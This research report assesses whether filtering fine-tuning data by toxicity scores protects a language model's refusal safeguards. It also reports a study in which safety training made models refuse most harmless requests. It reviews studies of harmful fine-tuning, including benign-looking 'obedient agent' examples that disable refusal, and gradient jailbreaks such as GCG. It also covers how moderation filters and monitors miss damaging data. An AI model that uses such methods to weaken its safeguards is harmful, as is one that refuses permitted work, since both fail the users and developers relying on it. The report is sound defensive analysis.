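# Costs of Filtering Fine-Tuning Data by Automated Toxicity Scores to Protect Safeguards

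## Fine-tuning, safeguards and toxicity scores

Toxicity filtering of fine-tuning data is a way of cleaning the examples on which a developer is about to train a language model further. A classifier, meaning a program that sorts text into categories, gives every example a toxicity score: a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely people are to see the text as rude, hateful or abusive. The developer then deletes every example that scores at or above a chosen number, the threshold. Developers already do this to the vast text collections that go into a model's first training, where Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, list it as a usual step after quality filtering and the removal of duplicates. There the aim is a model that produces less abuse. With fine-tuning data the filter has another possible use, which is to protect the model's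 safeguards, its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. (The word does not cover the separate filters that companies put around a model.)

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text, including harmful text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, usually in two stages. In the first, they train the model on requests paired with good replies, including harmful requests paired with refusals. In the second, they collect judgements about which of two replies is better and train the model towards the preferred kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for the second stage.

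The first stage can be small. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 256 more safety examples to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open Meta model that already refused most harmful requests. The model then refused every harmful request in their test set.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A firm might use it to teach a model the format of its legal summaries or the tone of its help desk. Each training example pairs a prompt with the response the developer wants. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those responses more probable, by minimising the sum of −log p(response | prompt) over all the examples. That sum has no term for refusal, so nothing in the procedure prevents a change that makes the wanted responses more probable but also weakens refusal.

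Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to each layer. *LoRA* (2021) reports that this reduces the number of trainable values by a factor of up to 10,000 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

### The 2023 finding

Later work on this problem mostly builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. Their main measure was the share of replies with the worst grade. They then fine-tuned two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on very different kinds of data.

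Openly harmful data did what one would expect, only faster. Ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%. Next the team wrote ten examples without a single toxic or sensitive word. In these the model adopts the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and cheerfully carries out innocent requests, such as writing something funny about cats. After ten passes over this little set the rate was 87.3%, up from zero. (The test requests addressed the model by its new name, so this shows what an attacker can get out of the model more than what an ordinary user would run into.)

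Well-meaning developers can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ordinary data. One pass over Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, another such collection, raised it somewhat less, from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten part of their earlier training, or that training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse.

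Newer models show the same effect. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With 256 safety examples added, the share was even higher, at 85.7%. They trained aggressively, making five passes over the data at 2.5 times the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2 on harmless data. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 69% to 55%, so a careful developer would probably have discarded it. With LoRA, the share was only 2.4% after 100 examples, but it reached 44.8% after 5,000. *RefusalGuard* (2026) likewise found that LoRA training on school mathematics problems weakened refusal in two models, though less than openly harmful data did. Harmless data can therefore weaken a model's safeguards, but how much depends heavily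 on the training method and settings.

A safety-degrading example is a training example that weakens safeguards, whether or not its content looks harmful. The obedient-agent examples fit this definition, and some quite ordinary ones seem to as well.

The usual measure of the damage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A tester sends the model a fixed list of these requests, a judge (normally another language model) marks each reply safe or unsafe, and the ASR is the share marked unsafe. The result depends a good deal on which requests are used and how replies are graded. Qi and colleagues used a strict version that counts only replies with the worst grade. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) used requests that automated attacks had reworked to get past refusal, and measured an average ASR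 of 18.8% before any fine-tuning. ASR levels from different studies are therefore mostly not comparable, though before-and-after comparisons within one study are safe enough.

### What a toxicity classifier measures

To build a toxicity classifier, many people rate a large number of comments, and a model learns to predict their ratings from the words. The model can then score text that nobody has rated. Toxic-BERT, one of the two most important classifiers here, was trained on Wikipedia comments. Up to ten people rated each comment as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic".

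The score is the probability that a reader would call a comment toxic. A score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten readers would do so. It does not directly measure how vicious the comment is, so a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a cruel remark that half the readers miss.

The other classifier is Perspective API, an online service built to help run comment sections by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a version trained on 38 million human-labeled records in many languages, mostly English. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comment likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and lists uses such as giving feedback to commenters and helping moderators review posts faster. The service closes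 on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Toxic-BERT has much the same purpose. It is one of three models in Detoxify, a free software library from the company Unitary, and it scores text for general toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity-based hate.

So neither tool was designed to assess whether a text would help someone commit a crime, or how training on it would affect a language model.

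Moderation models come closer to the first of those. They are classifiers, often language models themselves, that judge text against a list of harm categories wider than toxicity. OpenAI's model has thirteen categories, including "illicit", which covers advice on how to break the law, such as how to shoplift. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the model's main purpose as helping developers protect their users and applications.

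*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta model that checks conversations between people and AI systems for six categories of harm, including weapons, drugs and criminal planning. The model classifies the user's message and the AI's reply separately, because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and is told to go to the zoo and steal one. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning. Later models of this kind differ in how many categories they cover. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists fourteen for Llama Guard 3 and four for Google's ShieldGemma.

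### One pair through the filter

Each fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with a response, so a filter has two texts to score. Pandey and colleagues examined toxicity as one of several dataset features that might predict a higher ASR, and ran Toxic-BERT on prompts and responses separately. The simplest filter using such scores deletes a pair if either score reaches a threshold. Qi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for both Perspective and Detoxify, while Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, kept the default of 0.5 for a different classifier. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also deletes more harmless text.

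Suppose a student's message in the training data reads "I am tired of writing this stupid essay", and the response offers a short outline to help the student continue.

1. The filter scores the prompt. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, the makers of Detoxify give the result for exactly this sentence: 99.7%, or 0.997.
2. It scores the response. An outline for an essay should come out close to zero; call it 0.01.
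3. It compares the higher score, 0.997, with the threshold of 0.7.
4. It deletes the pair, helpful response included.

Without the word "stupid", the sentence scores 0.0005 and the filter keeps the pair. The original sentence is a false positive, a harmless text that the classifier flags. Nothing in the pair would have taught a model to be abusive or to help a criminal.

The filter can also make the opposite mistake and keep something harmful. One of the datasets that Pandey and colleagues used contains the prompt "Write a manual for stealing a car", with a response that begins by advising the reader to find a weak key for the door. The pair insults nobody, and if both halves score below 0.7, the filter keeps it and the model trains on an example of answering a request it should refuse.

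Qi and colleagues ran several tools on 100 openly harmful instruction-answer pairs from their own attack. Perspective flagged 4 of the instructions and 17 of the answers, and Detoxify flagged 6 and 27. A filter that deletes a pair when either half is flagged would therefore have removed at most 21 pairs with Perspective and 33 with Detoxify, leaving at least two thirds in the training data. OpenAI's moderation model at the time flagged 21 of the answers, whereas GPT-4, with the usage policies and a grading scheme in its prompt, gave all 100 pairs the worst grade. Judging content more accurately clearly helps, but none of these tools, including GPT-4, flagged the obedient-agent examples, which contain no harmful content.

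Scoring the prompt can also remove examples that developers use to teach refusal. If a user makes a vile request in abusive language and the response politely declines, the filter deletes the pair because of the prompt. OpenAI warns developers that moderation models may also flag the refusal itself if it discusses the harmful subject.

### Toxic wording and harmful content

These mistakes arise because toxicity scores track wording that comes across as toxic to a reader, while safeguards concern content that somebody could use to do harm. The two often occur together, as in a threat, but a courteous, well-organised guide to defrauding pensioners is harmful without being rude, and a birthday message between two old friends can contain a slur without harming anyone. The scores can reflect more than single words. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports a score of 91% for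 the claim that women are not as smart as men, which contains no swear word.

The distinction also matters when measuring results. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six small models on Dolly with LoRA and counted toxic replies to 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke abuse. Five of the six models became more toxic, and the toxic share of replies from Google's Gemma-2B rose from 1.1% to 8.8%. These results don't show whether the safeguards held, because a model can become ruder and still refuse to explain how to launder money, or stay polite while explaining it. Testing the safeguards requires the ASR or a similar metric.

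### Whose text is at stake

False positives probably affect some people's data more than others', which makes them a more serious problem. Hanu, in *Detoxify*, warns that swearing and insults tend to raise a comment's score regardless of the author's tone or intent, and that this could disadvantage vulnerable minorities. Three kinds of harmless text are especially likely to be wrongly flagged.

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many African Americans use, with its own grammatical rules, vocabulary and pronunciation. A reclaimed slur, such as "queer", is one that members of the group it targeted use among themselves without hostility. An identity mention is any word that names a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", whatever the attitude of the surrounding text. "I am a gay black woman" contains several and expresses no hostility. Conversation AI, the research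 project behind Perspective, says its toxicity model scores text by how similar it is to comments that people have called toxic. Harmless writing can resemble such comments in vocabulary alone.

A filter's removal rate for a group is the share of that group's text it deletes. In principle, researchers can measure both which groups lose text and how much safety the deletion adds. To measure the loss, they compare removal rates between groups on text that people have checked and found harmless. To measure the added safety, they fine-tune the same model on the full data and on the filtered data, then compare the ASR. They also need a third model, fine-tuned after deleting the same number of examples at random. In the LoRA runs of Guo and colleagues, a smaller dataset alone was associated with a far lower ASR, so a filter could look protective simply because it left less to train on.

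## Whether toxic training data weakens safeguards

A toxicity filter can protect safeguards only if the examples it deletes would have weakened them. Pandey and colleagues came closest to testing this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on six datasets, measured each model's attack success rate (ASR), and checked which features of the data, including toxicity, correlated with a high ASR.

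*Accidental Vulnerability*, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, is a revised version of *Accidental Misalignment* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025). It reports the same attack success rates and correlations. To look for causes, the team had originally deleted parts of the data and trained again, but in the revision it replaced this with a statistical analysis of changes inside the model.

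### Six datasets, one model

Alpaca served as the harmless baseline. Three smaller datasets covered the specialist fields of electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity. The last two, LAT-Harmful and CB-Harmful, contain requests for help with things like fraud and hacking, along with answers that comply. The team fine-tuned with LoRA and stopped each run when the training loss (the average of −log p over the response words) fell to 1.3, so that all six models would fit their data about equally well.

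They then attacked each model with three methods from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and techniques for getting past refusal. The methods, GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ, automatically search for a string of text that makes the model more likely to comply. They guide the search with the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. The attacks covered 80 requests about crime, cybercrime, manipulation, dangerous chemicals and copyright. The team also sent the models all 400 HarmBench requests with no attack.

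| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average ASR, three attacks | ASR, plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 18.8% | 17.0% |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Law | 500 | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| LAT-Harmful | 4,948 | 42.5% | 57.0% |
| CB-Harmful | 4,994 | 61.7% | 62.3% |

The two harmful datasets weakened the safeguards. Under GCG, the original model complied with none of the 14 requests about crime, while the models tuned on harmful data complied with seven and eight. Under PEZ, CB-Harmful also raised the ASR of two other models, from 23.0% to 54.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 21.3% to 52.5% for Falcon 7B. General ability declined only slightly. The lowest score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, was 66.5%, compared with 68.0% for the original Llama model.

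### Differences of one to three points

The four ordinary datasets raised the average attack success rate by between 1.2 and 2.9 points. Of the 240 attempts on each model (three attacks on each of 80 requests), 45 succeeded against the original model, 49 against the Alpaca model and 52 against the legal model. On the 400 plain requests, ordinary data added at most three successes. Some of the extra successes were fairly mild. Under GCG, the legal model complied with four more requests than the original, and its largest increase was in copyright, where most of the requests are for song lyrics or passages from books.

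Chance alone can produce differences of this size. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and on an equally large part of Alpaca. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe instructions that each model carried out. After four passes over Dolly, that share was 73% in one Llama run and 82% in another.

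This nine-point gap was the widest they saw, and part of it came from randomness in the replies rather than in the training. Their models were also far less safe than those of Pandey and colleagues, so nine points can't be applied directly as an error margin for the latter's results. But Pandey and colleagues report no repeat runs, and the choice of requests adds uncertainty. Even if all 240 attempts were independent, an ASR of 20% would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. The increases for Alpaca, engineering, law and cybersecurity are therefore too small to interpret, but the increases of 24 and 43 points for the harmful datasets are much larger than noise could explain.

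Studies in this field still often run each experiment only once. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which compares three defences against harmful fine-tuning, used ten harmful prompts and one run per defence. According to its limitations section, a gap between refusal rates of 50% and 20% was not statistically significant with that sample size.

Ordinary fine-tuning can still weaken safeguards. Qi et al. and Guo et al. both measured large increases after training on Alpaca. Pandey et al. probably saw so little damage because they used LoRA and stopped early.

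### The correlation with toxicity

For each dataset, Pandey and colleagues averaged the Toxic-BERT scores of the prompts and of the responses, and compared these averages with the ASRs. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and takes account only of the order of the values, not of their size. It came to 0.708 for prompt toxicity and 0.701 for response toxicity. Both had p-values of about 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the two things were in fact unrelated.)

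These p-values are much too small. They match a sample of 18, the number you get by counting each of the six datasets three times, once per attack. But a dataset's toxicity and the model trained on it are the same for all three attacks, so there are only six cases. With six cases, a correlation of 0.708 has a p-value of about 0.12, which few researchers would call significant.

The two harmful datasets also account for nearly all of the correlation. They have the highest toxicity and the highest ASRs, although Pandey and colleagues found that even these datasets had low average toxicity scores. Among the other four datasets, toxicity does not predict ASR. The legal dataset has the least toxic prompts of the six, yet its model has the same ASR as the cybersecurity model, whose training prompts have toxicity scores about nine times as high.

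Any feature that ranks CB-Harmful highest and LAT-Harmful second will have a correlation between about 0.66 and 0.76 with the 18 published ASRs, however it ranks the other four datasets. Toxicity's correlation of 0.708 is therefore roughly what one would expect if it only separated the harmful datasets from the harmless ones.

Other features separate the harmful datasets from the rest equally well. Response length had a correlation of 0.714, slightly higher than that of toxicity. Responses averaged 374 tokens (words or pieces of words) in CB-Harmful and 123 in LAT-Harmful, against 46 to 105 in the other datasets. The variety of words in the responses had a correlation of −0.714. Pandey and colleagues tested thirteen features and found six significant, and those are the only six on which the two harmful datasets have the two highest or two lowest values. This evidence gives a developer as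 much reason to delete long answers as toxic ones.

### Drift inside the model

In the revised version, Pandey and colleagues tried to get from correlation to cause with a mediation analysis, a method that estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. The supposed cause was a feature of the dataset, such as prompt toxicity. The intermediate step was drift in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers in which it encodes a text while processing it. They saved the model every 50 training steps and defined the drift at step t as

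Δcos(t) = 1 − (h_t · h_{t−50}) / (‖h_t‖ ‖h_{t−50}‖),

where h_t is the representation at that step. The value is zero if the representation still points in the same direction as 50 steps earlier, and it grows as the two directions diverge. The analysis then divides each feature's total effect on the ASR into an indirect effect, which runs through drift, and a direct effect, which is everything else.

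| Feature | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt toxicity | 0.82 (p = 0.005) | 0.06 (p = 0.922) | 0.88 (p = 0.047) |
| Response toxicity | 0.10 (p < 0.0002) | 0.84 (p = 0.588) | 0.94 (p = 0.039) |
| Prompt length | −0.60 (p = 0.114) | −0.12 (p = 0.710) | −0.72 (p = 0.043) |
| Prompt sentiment | −0.59 (p = 0.175) | −0.01 (p = 0.976) | −0.60 (p = 0.047) |
| Prompt word variety | 0.68 (p = 0.116) | −0.03 (p = 0.917) | 0.64 (p = 0.047) |
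| Response word variety | −0.89 (p = 0.028) | 0.12 (p = 0.786) | −0.77 (p = 0.045) |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that toxic prompts increase drift, which increases vulnerability, and that toxic responses affect vulnerability directly. Their own figures do not support the claim about responses. With a p-value of 0.588, an estimate as large as 0.84 would occur more than half the time if there were no direct effect. The significant part of the effect runs through drift and makes up only about a tenth of the total.

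The result for prompts looks stronger. Its indirect effect would survive the usual correction for testing six features at once, although none of the six total effects would. But this analysis measures ASR under a more powerful attack than the three above. The attack changes the numerical encoding of the prompt directly, without having to find real words, and it already succeeded 62.5% of the time against the original model. Averaged over ten checkpoints, the ASR under this attack was 69.8% for CB-Harmful and 65.8% for Alpaca. That gap is four points, compared with 41 under the ordinary attacks, and the team describes these ASRs as showing "limited consistent trends".

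Drift doesn't follow the ASR closely either. Over the first 50 steps, it was about 23 times as large for CB-Harmful as for Alpaca. By step 500, Alpaca's drift was about 24 times as large as CB-Harmful's, yet the CB-Harmful model still had a slightly higher ASR.

A deeper problem is that the analysis does not account for harmful content. Mediation estimates are causal only if no omitted variable affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Harmful content could well be such a variable. Answers about how to commit fraud or hack an account may contain some toxic wording, and they may also shift the model's representations and teach it to comply. If so, the analysis attributes effects of the content to toxicity. Response length could distort the estimates in the same way. It tied for the strongest correlation with the ASR of any feature, but the published results omit it and report prompt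 length instead, which had no significant correlation with the ASR.

### Deleting the most toxic fifth

The published version doesn't test a filter, but the 2025 version included something close to one. Pandey and colleagues removed the 20% of examples that looked worst on a given feature from the cybersecurity and CB-Harmful datasets, fine-tuned the model on the rest, and attacked it with PEZ.

For CB-Harmful, deleting the examples with the most toxic prompts lowered the ASR from 58.8% to 55.0%, a reduction of three requests out of 80. Deleting those with the most toxic responses lowered it to 57.5%, a reduction of one request. Deleting by response length lowered it further, to 53.8%, and deleting by the emotional tone of the prompts lowered it to 50.0%. In the cybersecurity dataset, all six deletions lowered the ASR from 22.5% to 21.3%, a difference of one request.

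The paper presents these changes as evidence that the features matter, and reports the cybersecurity result as a reduction of 5.56%. But it has no comparison model trained after deleting a random fifth of the data, so we can't tell whether toxicity contributed to the changes. The experiment also removed a fixed share of the data rather than everything above a threshold, so it shows little about how a filter set to 0.7 would perform. If anything, it suggests a small effect, because the model still complied with more than half of the requests after a fifth of a harmful dataset was removed.

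### Toxic replies and refusal

The belief that toxicity and weak safeguards are linked may come partly from studies that measured the toxicity of a model's replies. Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Dolly in several cases undid most of the developer's reduction in toxic replies. Google's training had reduced the toxic share of Gemma-2-2B's replies from 6.6% to 0.6%, and one pass over Dolly brought it back to 6.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 7.8% to 4.1% and then rose to 7.3%. Dolly contains no deliberately toxic text, so a model can become more toxic without toxic training data.

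Hawkins and colleagues also tested models that other people had modified and shared online, including some modified specifically to refuse less. One of these, a version of Llama-2-7B, gave toxic replies 10% of the time. A similar version of Gemma-2-2B did so only 0.8% of the time, hardly more than the original. If that modification worked as intended, it made the Gemma model refuse much less often with little effect on its toxicity.

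Fraser and colleagues also found that toxicity and compliance did not always rise together when they used Perspective to score replies to requests for hate speech. As they trained Mistral on Dolly, its replies became more toxic on average. Llama complied with more and more unsafe requests, but the average toxicity of its replies barely changed. When asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner, the Llama model produced a harmless remark about the economy, which scored 0.04 but still counted as compliance. When asked for abuse of Asian students, the same model criticized the user for xenophobia. That refusal scored 0.548, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would delete it from a training set.

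### Varying toxicity alone

A proper test would vary toxic wording and harmful content separately, using four datasets of equal size with examples of similar length. One might contain polite instructions for fraud, another the same instructions in abusive language, a third polite gardening advice and the last the same gardening advice in abusive language. If abusive wording raised the attack success rate while the content stayed the same, toxic wording itself would be weakening the safeguards. If only the fraud instructions raised it, a toxicity filter would help only to the extent that harmful examples also contain toxic wording.

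The closest work to half of this experiment comes from research on programming. In *SoK*, a survey of security problems in AI systems that write code, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) drew two sets of 2,000 comments, one toxic and one benign, from Civil Comments, a large collection of online comments that people have rated for toxicity. They matched the sets closely in length, at about 72 tokens per comment. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a larger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on each set separately with identical settings, and had each model solve Python problems five times. They checked the resulting code for faults with two automatic tools, Bandit and Pylint.

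Training on toxic comments led to more faults than training on benign ones in all six matched comparisons. For Llama, the fault rate was 18.4% after one pass over the toxic set and 14.9% after one pass over the benign set. After eight passes, the rates were 20.3% and 15.5%. The differences for Qwen were smaller, and only one of its four comparisons was significant. Across all six pairs, the toxic rate was 18% higher in relative terms (p = 0.004). The survey's headline figures include toxic runs that have no benign counterpart. They suggest a larger gap, with increases over the original models of 34% for toxic data and 16% for benign data.

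This is a better design than comparing six unrelated datasets, because neither set consists of instructions for committing crimes. But almost all of Llama's increase came from Pylint, a general checker of code quality. Bandit, which checks specifically for security weaknesses, flagged 0.95% after one pass over toxic comments and 1.20% after benign ones, and the two rates were nearly equal after eight passes. Wu and colleagues had switched off several Pylint warnings unrelated to security, but some of the remaining warnings may still reflect sloppy code rather than insecure code. The p-values also come from repeated tests of the same trained models, so they don't account for the variation between training runs that Fraser and colleagues measured.

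More importantly, Wu and colleagues didn't measure refusal. Writing faulty code for an innocent request is a different failure from helping a criminal. Their experiment gives some reason to suspect that toxic text does more damage than similar harmless text, but it provides no estimate of the effect on the ASR. No 2026 experiment is known to have varied toxicity while holding harmful content fixed, though one may exist.

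The obedient-agent examples of Qi and colleagues contained no toxic words but destroyed the safeguards almost completely, so training data doesn't have to be toxic to weaken safeguards. Fraser and colleagues kept all the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones written by the Llama model itself. Training on these did far less damage than training on the original answers, and after one pass over the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than before. Since the prompts were identical, prompt toxicity cannot explain the difference in damage.

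Harmful prompts can even strengthen refusal when the training rewards it. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes safety training on adversarial prompts, which are requests worded to get past refusal. On one test, this training reduced the attack success rate (ASR) against a model with 8 billion weights from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, but the model's refusals of harmless requests that resembled such attacks rose from about a fifth to between 74% and 84%. Nobody scored these prompts for toxicity, so the comparison with toxic data is loose. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that unpleasant prompts weaken safeguards by themselves, and it suggests that the responses a model learns to give matter more than how the requests are worded.

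## How much protection a toxicity filter gives

The protection a toxicity filter can give safeguards depends on how many harmful examples sound toxic. Published scores for two harmful datasets suggest that very few do.

### The most that Toxic-BERT could delete

Of the six datasets that Pandey and colleagues tested, CB-Harmful raised the attack success rate (ASR) the most. Their appendix reports that its Toxic-BERT scores averaged 0.0328 for prompts and 0.0203 for responses. These averages put an upper limit on how much a filter with a fixed threshold could delete.

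The calculation, which is not in their paper, uses Markov's inequality. For any quantity X that is never negative, and any threshold a above zero,

P(X ≥ a) ≤ mean(X) / a.

Because no score is below zero, the averages of 0.0328 for prompts and 0.0203 for responses limit how many can score 0.5 or more. The limit is 0.0328 / 0.5 = 6.6% of prompts and 0.0203 / 0.5 = 4.1% of responses. If 7% of prompts scored 0.5 or more, for example, they alone would add at least 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035 to the average, which is more than the actual 0.0328.

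At a threshold of 0.5, a filter that deletes a pair when either the prompt or the response reaches the threshold keeps at least 89% of CB-Harmful, or more than 4,460 of its 4,994 pairs. The filter removes the most pairs, 10.6%, if no toxic prompt is paired with a toxic response. At 0.7 it keeps at least 92%. For LAT-Harmful, the other harmful dataset, the minimum at 0.5 is just under 91%.

The real number of deletions is probably even lower. Markov's limit is exact only if every flagged text scores exactly 0.5 and all the others score zero, but the highest scores in CB-Harmful are above 0.99. Cantelli's inequality, a related result that also uses the standard deviations given in the appendix, lowers the limit for prompts to 4.7%, so the filter keeps at least 91% of the pairs.

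When Pandey and colleagues deleted the fifth of CB-Harmful with the most toxic prompts, one attack's success rate fell by less than four percentage points. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would delete at most about half as many examples. A lower threshold would catch more harmful examples, since CB-Harmful's prompts score about 20 times as high on average as those of Alpaca, the harmless baseline. But the threshold would have to be so low that much of the deleted text would be text hardly any reader would object to.

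At the other extreme, a filter would remove nothing from the legal dataset, because none of its texts scores above 0.0132. Its average scores (0.0007 for prompts and 0.0008 for responses) are lower than Alpaca's (0.0016 and 0.0044), yet the model trained on it had a slightly higher ASR than the model trained on Alpaca. This difference in ASR is too small to show that legal text is more dangerous, but if the legal examples did weaken the safeguards a little, no toxicity filter would have prevented it.

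### How few harmful examples are enough

Deleting a tenth of the harmful examples could still be worthwhile if each one did a lot of damage. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, measured how the damage grows with the share of harmful examples. They trained Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, mostly school mathematics problems, and varied the share that were harmful. Their harmful score, which rises as the model produces more harmful output, was 2.2% with no harmful examples, 16.2% when a tenth of the examples were harmful, 57.3% at three tenths and 71.3% at half.

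Perfectly filtering the dataset with 30% harmful examples would lower the score by about 55 points. A filter that found only one in ten of the harmful examples would reduce their share to about 28%, and the score would still be about 53%, based on linear interpolation between the published figures.

With other training settings, far fewer harmful examples can remove the safeguards almost completely. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) added 100 examples from LAT-Harmful to 1,000 harmless dialogue summaries. Three training passes over this mixture raised the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 4% to 98%. By the calculation above, a Toxic-BERT filter at 0.5 would on average miss at least 90 of the 100 harmful examples. Hu and colleagues did not test that filter, but a model trained on 90 such examples would be unlikely to be much safer than one trained on 100.

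### Moderation models as filters

Moderation models should do better, because they screen for harmful content as well as abuse. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested five filters on 1,500 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, performed best.

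| Filter | Harmful questions removed | Share removed | Left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,108 | 74% | 392 |
| WildGuard | 1,075 | 72% | 425 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 860 | 57% | 640 |
| ShieldGemma | 771 | 51% | 729 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 602 | 40% | 898 |

Yang and colleagues then measured how much damage the 392 missed questions could do. They added them, with their harmful answers, to five ordinary training sets for tasks such as writing database queries and summarising chats. They fine-tuned five models on each set, making 25 runs, and counted how many of 700 other harmful questions each model answered. For comparison they repeated all the runs with no harmful pairs, with 100 or 500 random ones, and with all 1,500. These are the averages of their 25 published results for each condition:

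| Harmful pairs in the training data | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| 100, chosen at random | 23.9% |
| 392, missed by GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| 500, chosen at random | 50.1% |
| All 1,500 | 56.8% |

Filtering with GPT-4o removed about three quarters of the harmful pairs but prevented only half of the rise in the attack success rate. The first few hundred harmful pairs cause most of that rise and later ones add little, so a filter has to remove nearly all harmful pairs to keep the model safe.

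The filter did better than random deletion. A straight line between the results for 100 and 500 random pairs suggests that 392 random pairs would have produced an ASR of about 43%, compared with the 30.8% that Yang and colleagues measured for the 392 that the filter kept. GPT-4o therefore seems to have removed pairs that were more damaging than average.

The protection also depended heavily on the model. Filtering lowered the average ASR from 55.5% to 11.9% for Llama-2 7B, but only from 55.0% to 48.7% for Mistral 7B. Llama-2 had stronger safeguards before fine-tuning, when it answered none of the harmful questions and Mistral answered nearly 12%. A developer starting from a weakly protected model would probably gain least from a filter.

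Hu and colleagues used two moderation models as baselines for their defence. They combined the dialogue summaries with 100 LAT-Harmful pairs, 100 of Anthropic's red-team conversations (in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour), or 100 obedient-agent examples (which contain no harmful content).

| 100 added examples | ASR, no filter | ASR, OpenAI moderation | ASR, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
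| LAT-Harmful | 98% | 75% | 7% |
| Red-team conversations | 16% | 21% | 11% |
| Obedient agent | 75% | 29% | 53% |

The Llama Guard result for LAT-Harmful is the best evidence that a content filter can protect safeguards. Filtering with Llama Guard brought the ASR almost back to the original model's 4% and barely changed the quality of the summaries. OpenAI's filter was much less reliable. When Hu and colleagues mixed LAT-Harmful examples with other ordinary data, OpenAI's filter lowered the ASR from 97% to 52% for school mathematics and from 99% to 87% for news classification, but the ASR rose from 96% to 98% for a set of easy science questions.

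The red-team conversations include toxic text, so they are closest to what a toxicity filter is meant to catch. They were also by far the least damaging of the three datasets. OpenAI's filter seems to have made the damage slightly worse, by five points, but the paper reports only one figure per condition for this data, so the difference could easily be noise.

The obedient-agent result is harder to explain. OpenAI's moderation scores for these examples looked much like those for harmless data, yet filtering by those scores cut the ASR from 75% to 29%. Chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation, since these figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 12 and 14 points. Perhaps the filter deleted some of the examples for incidental reasons, and the smaller set did less damage. Hu and colleagues did not compare the filter with random deletion, so this explanation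 is untested.

Catch rates can also be much lower than those Yang and colleagues found. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught about 30% of harmful requests on average across 24 benchmarks, but only about 5% of 105 harmful requests that the protected model would answer. These tests used only the requests. A filter for training data could also check the responses, and a harmful response is often easier to recognise than the request that prompted it.

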